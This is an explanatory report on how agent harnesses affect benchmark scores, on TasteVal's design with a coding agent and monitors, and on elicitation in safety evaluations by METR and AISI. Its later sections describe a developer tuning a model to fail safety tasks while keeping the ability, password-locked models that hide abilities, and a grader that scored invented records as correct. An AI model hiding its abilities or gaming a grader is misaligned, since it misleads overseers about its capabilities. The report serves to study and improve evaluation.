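Many published comparisons still show large effects. In the most quoted one, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in Scale's harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Scale Labs publishes the first figure, with a margin of ±3.6 points. The second is self-reported, according to a chart by Quesma (2026), so the 9.5-point gap could come from differences in how the two organisations ran the test as well as from the harnesses. Morph gives a similar comparison for GPT-5.2 Codex, which scored 41.0% in Scale's harness and 56.4% in its vendor's.

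The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs models in several harnesses, found larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes its results for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a smaller and cheaper version of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's generalist harness, and GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%. The test has only 50 tasks, but each gap is 17 tasks, too many to attribute to chance.

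HAL's board has few such pairs, though. The data used in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 models and two harnesses but only 26 combinations, so just two models ran in both. Zhang and colleagues quote gaps for three, which suggests that the two groups used different versions of the data. Either way, most models on the board have a score from only one harness, so a reader can't tell how they would have done in the other.

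Zhang and colleagues report that when software automatically revised GPT-5.4's harness, the model's score rose from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, a newer version of the set of technical computer tasks that Anthropic audited. In another case, a new prompt, extra software around the model and added checks raised one model's score from 52.8% to 66.5%. Removing tools can also help. Zhang and colleagues cite the software company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, after which the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

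The apparent effect of a harness sometimes comes from how testers connect it to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A tester who stopped at the minimal adapter would have concluded that the harness was poor.

### Splitting the variance

To measure how much the model and the harness each affect scores, a tester can run several models in several harnesses and divide the variance in scores among its sources. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their overall mean. Here is an invented example.

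| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Average | 55 | 46 | 50.5 |

The four scores differ from 50.5 by 9.5, 10.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The average of the squared differences is the total variance, 50.75, which has three parts.

- **Model.** The model averages, 50 and 51, are each 0.5 from the mean, and 0.5² = 0.25.
- **Harness.** The harness averages, 55 and 46, are each 4.5 from the mean, and 4.5² = 20.25.
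- **Interaction.** This is what remains because a harness suits one model better than another. If the two effects simply added up, model A would score 50.5 − 0.5 + 4.5 = 54.5 in harness 1. It actually scores 60, which is 5.5 more. The other three scores also miss their predictions by 5.5, and 5.5² = 30.25.

So 50.75 = 0.25 + 20.25 + 30.25. The model accounts for only 0.5% of the variance, but the choice of model still matters within each harness. Model A is 10 points better in harness 1 and 12 points worse in harness 2. These differences nearly cancel in the averages, so they show up as interaction.

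Liu and Han's results contain a real case that looks much like this. They ran seven models in three harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many tasks two of the models solved in each of two runs.

| | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |

HY4-Preview scores higher than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in mini-SWE-agent, lower in OpenCode, and the same in Claude Code. The reversal appears in both runs, but this pair is an unusually stark example among the 21 possible pairs, and 45 tasks is a small test. On 445 easier tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were within two points of each other, so its better result in OpenCode may be partly luck or may apply only to hard problems.

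### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks and among models of similar ability, a better harness often adds more to a score than a slightly better model does. Their reasoning is that a model receives only the information the harness gives it, and can't recover from a mistake unless the harness reports it. If they are right, many rankings attribute the harness's contribution to the model.

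They tested this with three models on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Their minimal harness kept the whole history, described every tool at length and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness shortened the history, offered fewer tools and retried failed calls. The full harness also checked each step, watched for loops and could return to an earlier state. The scores below are averages of two runs.

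| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Switching harnesses changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within one harness changed the score by at most 5. Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance in scores across harnesses for each model and across models for each harness, and found that the first was 7.8 times as large on average.

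Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) prove in *MedicalHarness* that both halves of that ratio include the interaction between harness and model, so it isn't quite a comparison of one with the other. In the invented example, the halves would be 20.25 + 30.25 = 50.5 and 0.25 + 30.25 = 30.5. Dividing the variance of Zhang and colleagues' nine scores into three parts instead gives 16.67 for the harness, 0.56 for the model and 1.81 for the interaction. The harness then accounts for about 88% of the total, so the correction makes their result look even stronger.

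The more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues picked the three models because a coding leaderboard rated them almost equal, at 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, but built the three harnesses to differ. Those choices favor finding that the harness matters more than the model. They say that their ratio is not universal, and that the variance depends on which harnesses a tester samples. They also admit that harnesses affect the leaderboard they used to find comparable models.

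Their evidence that rankings reverse is also weaker than it looks. They count six reversals in nine comparisons, but three of these depend on a half-point lead, and in each of the three the models tied in one of the two runs. Liu and Han cite a study in which scores from ten runs of an unchanged model and harness on SWE-bench Verified varied by as much as six points.

Later work mostly finds smaller harness effects. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and searching long patient records, with three runs of each combination. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. Changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness in all four kinds of task. But when Wang and colleagues looked at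 only three of the five models, the harness mattered more than the model in searching patient records, and the ratio of the harness's effect to the model's rose from 0.64 to 1.45.

Liu and Han ran the same model in the same harness again, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hard tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13% with a second run, 13% with a different harness, and 26% with a different model. Averaged over four models on the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The harness hardly affected the ranking when the models were clearly unequal. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the hard tasks in every harness, and none of the other six models solved more than 27 in any.

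Contamination could make harness differences on SWE-bench Verified look too small. According to Morph, OpenAI deprecated this test in February 2026 because of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the tasks in training. A model that remembers a solution needs less help from its harness. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) avoided most of this problem by using private projects and recent contest problems. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one. GPT-5.5 scored 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, though the uncertainty intervals extended several points in each direction.

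The average for Opus 4.8 may hide two opposite effects. With Anthropic's harness, the model scored 9.0 points lower on 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points higher on 19 contest tasks. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data and says a new study should test it.

Harnesses can still matter a great deal in some conditions. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a context window of only 20,480 tokens. A harness that shortened old tool results and responded when the model got stuck raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. Wang and colleagues found that with normal context windows, harnesses summarised the history in only 2 to 5% of attempts, so better summaries could rarely have helped.

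Liu and Han found another clear effect with Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two harnesses on the larger set. The gap came from how the harnesses handled replies that exceeded the permitted length. Claude Code prompted the model to continue after such a cut-off, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. A longer limit seemed to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

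The studies are easier to reconcile if the quality of a harness matters more than its size. Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness gave the model long descriptions of many tools, while mini-SWE-agent, which does about as well as Claude Code, gives it one tool and a short prompt. On present evidence, replacing a poor harness with a good one can affect a score more than switching between similar models, but switching between well-made coding harnesses usually doesn't.

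### Noise, and a harness that did everything

Some large harness effects may be mostly noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026; a different Zhang) ran three models in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench, a customer-service test. Changing the harness moved a model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, but each combination had only 15 tasks, so this is a difference of four tasks. The researchers ran each task once and say that the noise in a single run is about as large as the spread. They present the figures as estimates and do not claim a significant difference.

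The same paper describes a harness that performed nearly all of the task. In ComtradeBench, an agent has to collect trade records from a faulty online service, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the result. In the published set-up, the harness handled these steps itself, including retrying failed requests and moving through the pages of results. Claude and Kimi each scored 97.5 out of 100. A trivial actor, a script with no language model, scored 96.8, which shows that the interface wasn't thin.

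The scoring was also faulty. It checked the form of a submission and the agent's own report, so invented records earned the same 0.987 as correct ones. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues gave the decisions back to the model and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Eight models then scored between 0.000 and 0.974. The two at zero, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, failed to submit usable data, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would have handled the faults. Repairing only the scoring left every model tied, because the harness still produced identical submissions.

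ComtradeBench also shows a limit of the variance split. The split measures how much scores change when a tester changes the model or harness, not how much of the task each one does. If two harnesses both remove the duplicates perfectly, swapping them doesn't change the score, so the harness's share of the variance is zero even though it did that part of the task. Liu and Han's finding that Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent get similar scores therefore doesn't by itself prove that either is thin. For mini-SWE-agent, the better evidence of thinness is how little it contains.

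### Which comparison answers which question

The invented example gives a different winner depending on how the tester handles the harness.

| Method | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lock harness 1 | A leads by 10 | Which model is better in harness 1? |
| Lock harness 2 | B leads by 12 | Which model is better in harness 2? |
| Average over both | B leads by 1 | Which model does better across these harnesses? |
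| Use each model's better harness | A leads by 8 | Which model can do more with a harness that suits it? |
| Disclose the harness | No ranking by itself | What produced this score? |

A locked harness is the simplest and cheapest choice. SWE-bench's bash-only ranking uses one. So does the coding test DeepSWE, whose current results, published by Epoch AI, all come from mini-SWE-agent. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs every model on SWE-bench Pro in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). TasteVal goes further by giving people and models the same coding agent.

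It is hard to keep a harness locked. The five highest entries on Scale's SWE-bench Pro board used mini-SWE-agent and the others did not, although the board is often described as standardised. Some entries also had a limit of 50 turns, while the rest had 250. A harness can also change over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its harness for that test in February 2026, so a newer model's improvement over an older one may be partly due to the upgrade.

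A locked harness may also favour models that suit it. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another. This problem seems less serious for the leading commercial models. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses on the hard tasks. On the larger set it scored about two points higher in Claude Code, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

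Running every model in several harnesses, which researchers call a factorial design, shows whether a ranking depends on the harness. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least two models and two harnesses, with the tasks, time limits and scoring held constant. Using 22 benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate how well two harnesses agree on the order of the same models on the same tasks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The estimates range from 0.151 to 0.852 across benchmarks, so a single harness may be good enough for ranking models on some tests and nearly useless on others. The nine HAL benchmarks each have only two or three harnesses, so the individual estimates are rough.

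Adding tasks can't make up for a lack of harnesses. Hardy and colleagues show that with unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark can reach at most

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MH / *n*),

where σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MH is the variance of the interaction and *n* is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal, one harness gives a maximum of 0.5 and four give 0.8, however many tasks the test has. In their data, unlimited tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1. But complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, already ranked reliably, with values from 0.935 to 0.994. A company choosing between finished products has an easier measurement problem than a researcher comparing the models inside them.

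Using each model's best harness is closest to how vendors report scores from their own software. It suits a buyer who can choose both the model and the harness, but uneven effort and lucky scores can distort it, as in any best-interface comparison. Price also matters to a buyer. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the harness changed the success rate by at most 8 points but the number of tokens by a factor of 40. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks it solved.

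Disclosing the harness lets readers see what is being compared. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that lists the time and step limits, the tools, how the harness handles history and retries, what it records and checks, and what the agent may do without permission. ARC Prize discloses a little of this by labeling its scores Standard or Provider Adapter. A card can show that two scores came from different harnesses, but not how much of the gap the harnesses caused. It also needs exact version numbers, because popular coding harnesses get more than two updates a day.

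Liu and Han recommend a repeat run for any comparison of harnesses. By their calculation, a test with 45 tasks detects a real difference of 13 points only about half the time, while a test with 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. In one of their two runs on the larger set, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode when both used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a statistically significant difference. In the other run, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another.

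## TasteVal: a powerful interface made the same for everyone

TasteVal, the AI research test from October 2026, deliberately gives every test-taker an interface far more capable than a locked harness. The person or model taking the test decides which machine-learning experiments to run, and an AI coding agent writes the code and runs them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wanted to measure the choice of experiments separately from coding, because someone who has to do both can fail at either.

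The TasteVal paper defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The test supplies the problem, so it measures only the last two, which the paper calls experimental taste.

### The Researcher and the Coder

TasteVal calls the test-taker the Researcher and the coding agent the Coder. Its eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data, adapting existing models and predicting human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar one that they did not use. In it, the Researcher gets about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, from German to Zulu, and selects 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts good-quality text in all nine languages.

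An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, or after 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Only time when the chip is running counts towards the 40 hours, so the Researcher can think between experiments without using them up. Experiments run one at a time. The Researcher sees each submission's score on one set of data, but the final result comes from a hidden set.

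Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. They also gave 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 six attempts each at every task and averaged the results. Comparing a model's average with the best of about three experts favours the humans.

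People and models directed the same Coder, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code harness. Jaffe and Sherburn did not tell the Coder whether a person or a model had written its instructions.

### Keeping the Coder out of the design

A good coding agent could easily rescue a poor experiment by choosing better settings or trying an extra variant. The Coder's instructions forbid it to change what the Researcher asked for, fill in significant gaps or run experiments of its own. If an important detail is missing, the Coder must mark the experiment as failed and say what was missing. Its reports must not explain results or suggest what to try next.

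Two monitors, also running on Opus 4.8, enforce the division of labour. The first reads every experiment description before the Coder does. It rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and descriptions that tell the Coder how to write the code. Its decisions matched Jaffe and Sherburn's on all 30 descriptions they checked. The second reads the main text of each report and sends the report back if that text contains hidden test scores or research advice.

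The published example shows how much detail a Researcher has to provide. It describes a simple first experiment that gives each language an equal share of the 500 million tokens. It also specifies the order in which to take the documents, what to do when a language has too little text, how to shuffle the result and which figures to report. A request to "train on the best documents" would presumably fail, because the Coder would have to decide what "best" means.

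A third assistant, the Liaison, answers the Researcher's questions about the Coder's progress. Its instructions forbid research advice too.

### From GPU hours to a multiplier

TasteVal's main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much chip time two Researchers need to reach the same score. Suppose the best expert finishes with a score of 1 after the full 40 hours, while a model reaches 1 after 20 hours and goes on to 1.5. The model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If a weaker model finishes the 40 hours at 0.6, a score the expert reached after 10 hours, the weaker model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

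The comparison always uses the weaker side's final score and counts that side's whole budget as the time taken to reach it, which can give odd results. If the expert reached 1 after only 10 hours and never improved on it, the first model would still get a multiplier of 2, even though the expert reached that score sooner. The justification is that the expert spent the other 30 hours without finding anything better.

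Comparing a model directly with the experts works badly when the model is much better or worse than they are. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5, and convert the results into multiples of the expert baseline.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.72 and GPT-6 Astra 1.60, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the best experts. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, and leaving it out for everyone barely changed their results. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ enormously between them. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

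The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in this trend than in the figure for any one model.

They also measured how good the final results were, regardless of how quickly a model reached them. On this measure, Opus 5.5 was only 1.14 times as good as the best experts, and the trend has a doubling time of 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. Both sets of figures come from the same attempts. One likely reason they differ is that scores tend to rise slowly late in an attempt, so a model that finishes slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

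### When an identical helper cancels out

The multiplier is a ratio, so some effects of the Coder cancel out. In an invented example, an expert would need 24 hours to reach a certain score, and a model would need 12, if the Coder wasted no chip time for either.

| Chip time the Coder wastes | Expert | Model | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 hours | 12 hours | 2.0 |
| A quarter extra for both | 30 hours | 15 hours | 2.0 |
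| Six hours extra for both | 30 hours | 18 hours | 1.7 |
| A quarter extra for the expert only | 30 hours | 12 hours | 2.5 |

The Coder's effect cancels only in the second row, where it raises both times by the same proportion. In the third row both sides lose the same number of hours, which hurts the faster one more. The last row is the most worrying for TasteVal, because the Coder may understand a model's instructions better than a person's.

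There is some evidence that people had more trouble instructing it. In the best human attempts, the monitor rejected about 12% of proposed experiments, against 2% for Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of all rejections of human proposals were because the proposal left too much unspecified. The experts got better at this and had 69% fewer rejections per proposal in the last ten hours of chip time than in the first ten.

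Jaffe and Sherburn do not regard this as clear evidence that the set-up held people back, since a rejected proposal uses no chip time. No human attempt ran out of clock time either. This is a good answer for the rejected proposals, but a person who tends to leave things out may also write descriptions that pass the monitor and are then misinterpreted by the Coder. Those experiments use chip time, and we can't tell from the rejection figures how common they were.

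Such misunderstandings could explain all of Opus 5.5's lead only if they made the experts use 2.3 times as much chip time as they would have needed with a Coder that understood them as well as it understood the model. That seems unlikely, but at the bottom of the interval, 15% more chip time would be enough.

People and models also used the Coder differently. The best experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, usually changing one thing at a time, while Opus 5.5 proposed 24. Scoring a submission typically uses under ten minutes of chip time, so working in small steps uses more. If rejected and cancelled experiments are left out, scoring could have taken at most about six of an expert's 40 hours and four of the model's. That difference is too small to explain much of the lead. All the experts asked the Liaison questions, with a median of 28 per attempt. Only 69% of the models' attempts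 included any questions, and the median among those was four. If the Liaison accidentally gave some advice, it would mostly have helped the people.

The Coder might also suit some models better than others, as harnesses sometimes do in coding tests. The Coder, both monitors and the Liaison are all Claude models, and so are the two highest-scoring Researchers. A Claude model may write instructions that are easy for another Claude model to follow. GPT-6 Astra's multiplier was higher than Claude Opus 5's, so any such advantage was not decisive, but the intervals are too wide to rule out an advantage. Repeating some attempts with another company's model as the Coder would show whether the ranking changes.

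### Does the Coder lift weak designers most?

Working code helps most when the Researcher couldn't have written it. This is intended, and it doesn't distort a test of experimental taste. Help with designing the experiments would distort it, and some of the monitor's feedback comes close to such help. The monitor gives reasons when it rejects a vague proposal, which may alert a Researcher to a problem it had overlooked. Weak designers get more of this advice. GPT-4 had about 16 proposals rejected per attempt, while Opus 5.5 had about one every two attempts.

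The advice evidently didn't help GPT-4 much, since its multiplier was only 0.03. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried GPT-3.5, which had 58% of its proposals rejected. Its final results were only about a tenth of the way from a deliberately naive solution to the best expert's. These models serve as weak actors. Their poor results show that the Coder can't do good research for a Researcher with very little skill, but it might still help one that is nearly good enough.

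Jaffe and Sherburn also let Claude Opus 4.8 do both jobs, designing the experiments and writing the code. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, a ratio of 1.05 (95% interval 0.69 to 1.67). Separating the jobs therefore made no detectable difference to Opus 4.8. But the Coder was also Opus 4.8, so the result can't show how much the Coder helps a weaker programmer or hinders a better one. Nobody ran the same comparison with the experts, who would normally read their own code and logs and might get ideas from them.

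If the Coder helps weak designers most, it narrows the gaps between models, and the true trend is steeper than the measured one. Newer models may also be better at directing coding agents, which would bias the trend the other way, although a laboratory whose researchers already work through coding agents might count that skill as part of the job. Getting past the monitor can't account for much of the recent rise. The monitor rejected about 3% of proposals from GPT-5.2, the model released at the start of the faster trend, and 2% of those from Opus 5.5, while the multiplier rose eightfold.

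The software on the Researcher's side differed between models. The oldest models had a simpler harness, and one test changed Claude Opus 5's harness to keep the model from idling during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had ended. With this change, Opus 5 was an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

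### Taste or skill at raising a score

A test with a visible score may reward skill at raising that score more than taste. *rTaste* (2026), a study of early research judgement, discusses TasteVal alongside tests that give an agent a fixed metric, and describes it as measuring how efficiently a model's experiments reach an expert's score on a fixed task. Jaffe and Sherburn largely concede the point, writing that progress on TasteVal has come mainly from tuning settings and adapting known methods, and may slow if further gains need new ideas.

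A model classified 540 final submissions from 18 models by originality. None contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions were not very different: 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified one. So if TasteVal mostly measures metric optimisation, experienced researchers also optimised the metric when given the same 40 hours of computing.

To test how much the visible score matters, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks so that the Researcher no longer knew how submissions would be scored. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts did not take this version and might also have done worse on it, so the lower multipliers probably understate how well the models compare with people on it.

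Some weaknesses in judgement don't show up in the multiplier. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for luck, yet its multiplier was 1.72.

TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of problem. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite it as evidence that AI can now direct its own research better than experts can, but a test with assigned problems can't support a claim that broad. In their own political science test, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published but mostly failed to pick better questions, which suggests that this omission matters.

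TasteVal can score ideas by running them, but only within problems that somebody else has chosen. Tests that include choosing what to study need another way to decide which choices are good. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark uses the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers, who agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This method counts a good idea against the model if nobody pursued it.

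## Safety evaluations: why testers add help on purpose

TasteVal gives everyone the same coding agent so that the agent's help mostly cancels out. In a safety evaluation, however, testers also want to measure the effect of outside help. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what someone could achieve with it by writing careful prompts, connecting it to other software and trying repeatedly. A test that leaves out these methods can make a dangerous model look harmless.

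Safety evaluators therefore try to draw out the best performance a model can give, which they call elicitation. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives three reasons. If someone steals a model, or its developer publishes it, other people can retrain it. Even without that, a popular model will have many users trying many approaches, and it is hard to predict what clever prompts and tools might achieve. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the test's tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to get away with.

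A low score in a safety evaluation needs at least as much checking as a high score in a test of unaided capability, where the interface may have solved part or all of the task. The score may be low because the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out the test-taker's ability.

### Ways to get more out of a model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and criminal misuse. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* uses familiar additions to a model: prompts that encourage planning, tools, choosing the best of several answers, a harness that guides revisions, and copies of the model that criticise one another.

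METR's guidelines add fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a relatively small set of examples.

The right amount of help depends on whose misuse the testers are worried about. AISI considers a person's technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. If testers generate 100 answers and an expert picks the best, the result may show what an organised group with its own experts could get from the model. It overstates what a beginner could get, because a beginner might not recognise the best answer. Fine-tuning by outsiders matters most if they can obtain a copy of the model or the developer lets them retrain it.

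AISI cites 2023 research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. Developers have since trained some of the techniques into their models, as OpenAI did with chain-of-thought, so adding those techniques again may help less. Elicitation can still produce large gains, as when retained reasoning and compaction nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. But switching between well-made coding harnesses usually changes little, so testers can't assume the same gain for every model and task.

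An elicitation technique is hard to judge when nobody knows the best the model can do. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) solved this by using models trained to reveal an ability only when given a password. Researchers then tried to draw out the ability without the password, and fine-tuning worked best. METR suggests using a password-locked model to check a whole evaluation, since good elicitation should produce the same score with or without the lock. Passing would be encouraging, but a deliberately hidden ability may respond differently to elicitation than one nobody has noticed.

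### Which failures a tester may fix

Testers who keep improving the prompts and tools until a model solves the test tasks may end up solving part of the tasks themselves, as Zhang risked doing when he added a boulder solver for Pokémon. METR therefore recommends that testers use a development set of tasks while they improve the model's prompts, tools and training, and a separate test set for the final score. Testers also sort failures into three groups.

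- **Spurious failures** have little to do with ability, and a small fix would work on almost any task. For example, the harness may cut off the instructions, or the model may wait for approval from a user who doesn't exist.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical idea or struggle to use something it read earlier.
- **Tradeoffs** are easy to fix for one task, but the fix may cause trouble on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but might make more mistakes if told to check less.

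Testers should fix spurious failures even during the final test. They can try to fix real failures on the development set, but must accept any that remain on the test set. They can treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures.

In an invented example, a model solves 40 of 100 test tasks and fails 20 for spurious reasons, 10 because of tradeoffs and 30 because of real limitations. Its score could be 40% if testers repair none of the failures, 60% if they repair the spurious ones, or 70% if they also repair those caused by tradeoffs. METR allows testers to rerun a repaired task or count it as a success. Rerunning takes more work but is safer, because a model that stopped to wait for approval might have failed later anyway. METR acknowledges in its guide to the whole process that the method may overestimate a model's abilities if testers wrongly call failures spurious.

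The same distinction limits what testers may put in the prompt. They can give the current date or explain how the tools work, because this helps with every task. If the model needed a hint that applies to only one task, METR counts the failure as real. Similarly, ARC Prize allowed general API settings but not harnesses built for its games.

METR also warns that a much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the testers tuned the system to the development tasks, and that frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Companies want high scores on public rankings, but a company that wants permission to release a model may prefer a low score on a safety test. METR therefore says that testers must not lower the total by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat.

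Uneven effort can distort comparisons between models, as it can between people and programs, so testers should report the time, tokens and number of attempts they used on each model. AISI asks its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and record which techniques worked and which didn't. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering evaluations in advance and reporting them, which would meet part of Tao's demand that companies disclose their methods before a contest.

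### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measurement applies much of this. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. They gave AI agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people from one second to 30 hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it has an even chance of completing. The model usually finishes much faster than a person.

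To estimate the horizon, they fitted this curve to each model's results:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Since σ(0) is one half, *p* is 50% when *t* equals *h*.

Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the ratio is five, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour task. On the same curve, a harness that raised success on two-hour tasks from 50% to about 64% would double the 50% horizon to four hours. A moderate gain in success rate can therefore appear as a large gain in the horizon.

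The agents could run Python code and command-line programs, and the harness kept the record of their work short enough to fit in the context window. METR developed its harnesses on separate tasks and gave no advice specific to the test tasks. Most models used the same basic harness, but o1-preview and o1 had trouble with tools, so METR gave them different harnesses. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its current procedure. Testers use the development set to choose a harness for each model, then run each test task six times with token and time limits. They also check the records for cheating and for signs that the model needed more tokens.

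The human professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally received the same instructions and worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR paid them bonuses for finishing and for being fast. METR barred them from using AI on most of the longer tasks but allowed it on seven eight-hour research tasks, which may have raised the human scores there.

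These people were skilled but didn't know the projects. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with METR staff on a few problems in METR's own code, the staff were 5 to 18 times faster. A two-hour horizon therefore means roughly two hours of work for a capable newcomer, and perhaps much less for someone who maintains the code.

The human times come only from successful attempts. When Kwa and colleagues scored people by the same method as the model, they got a human time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure too low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up, which means some of the human failures were also what METR calls spurious.

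### What changing the harness did

In January 2026, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, which AISI developed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models on the original tasks under both systems.

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
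| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, which suggests they were somewhat sensitive to the prompts or other parts of the harness. METR also ran three of the models on a larger set of 228 tasks, where the two systems gave almost the same horizons. Changing the tasks seems to have mattered more. In the full update, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance.

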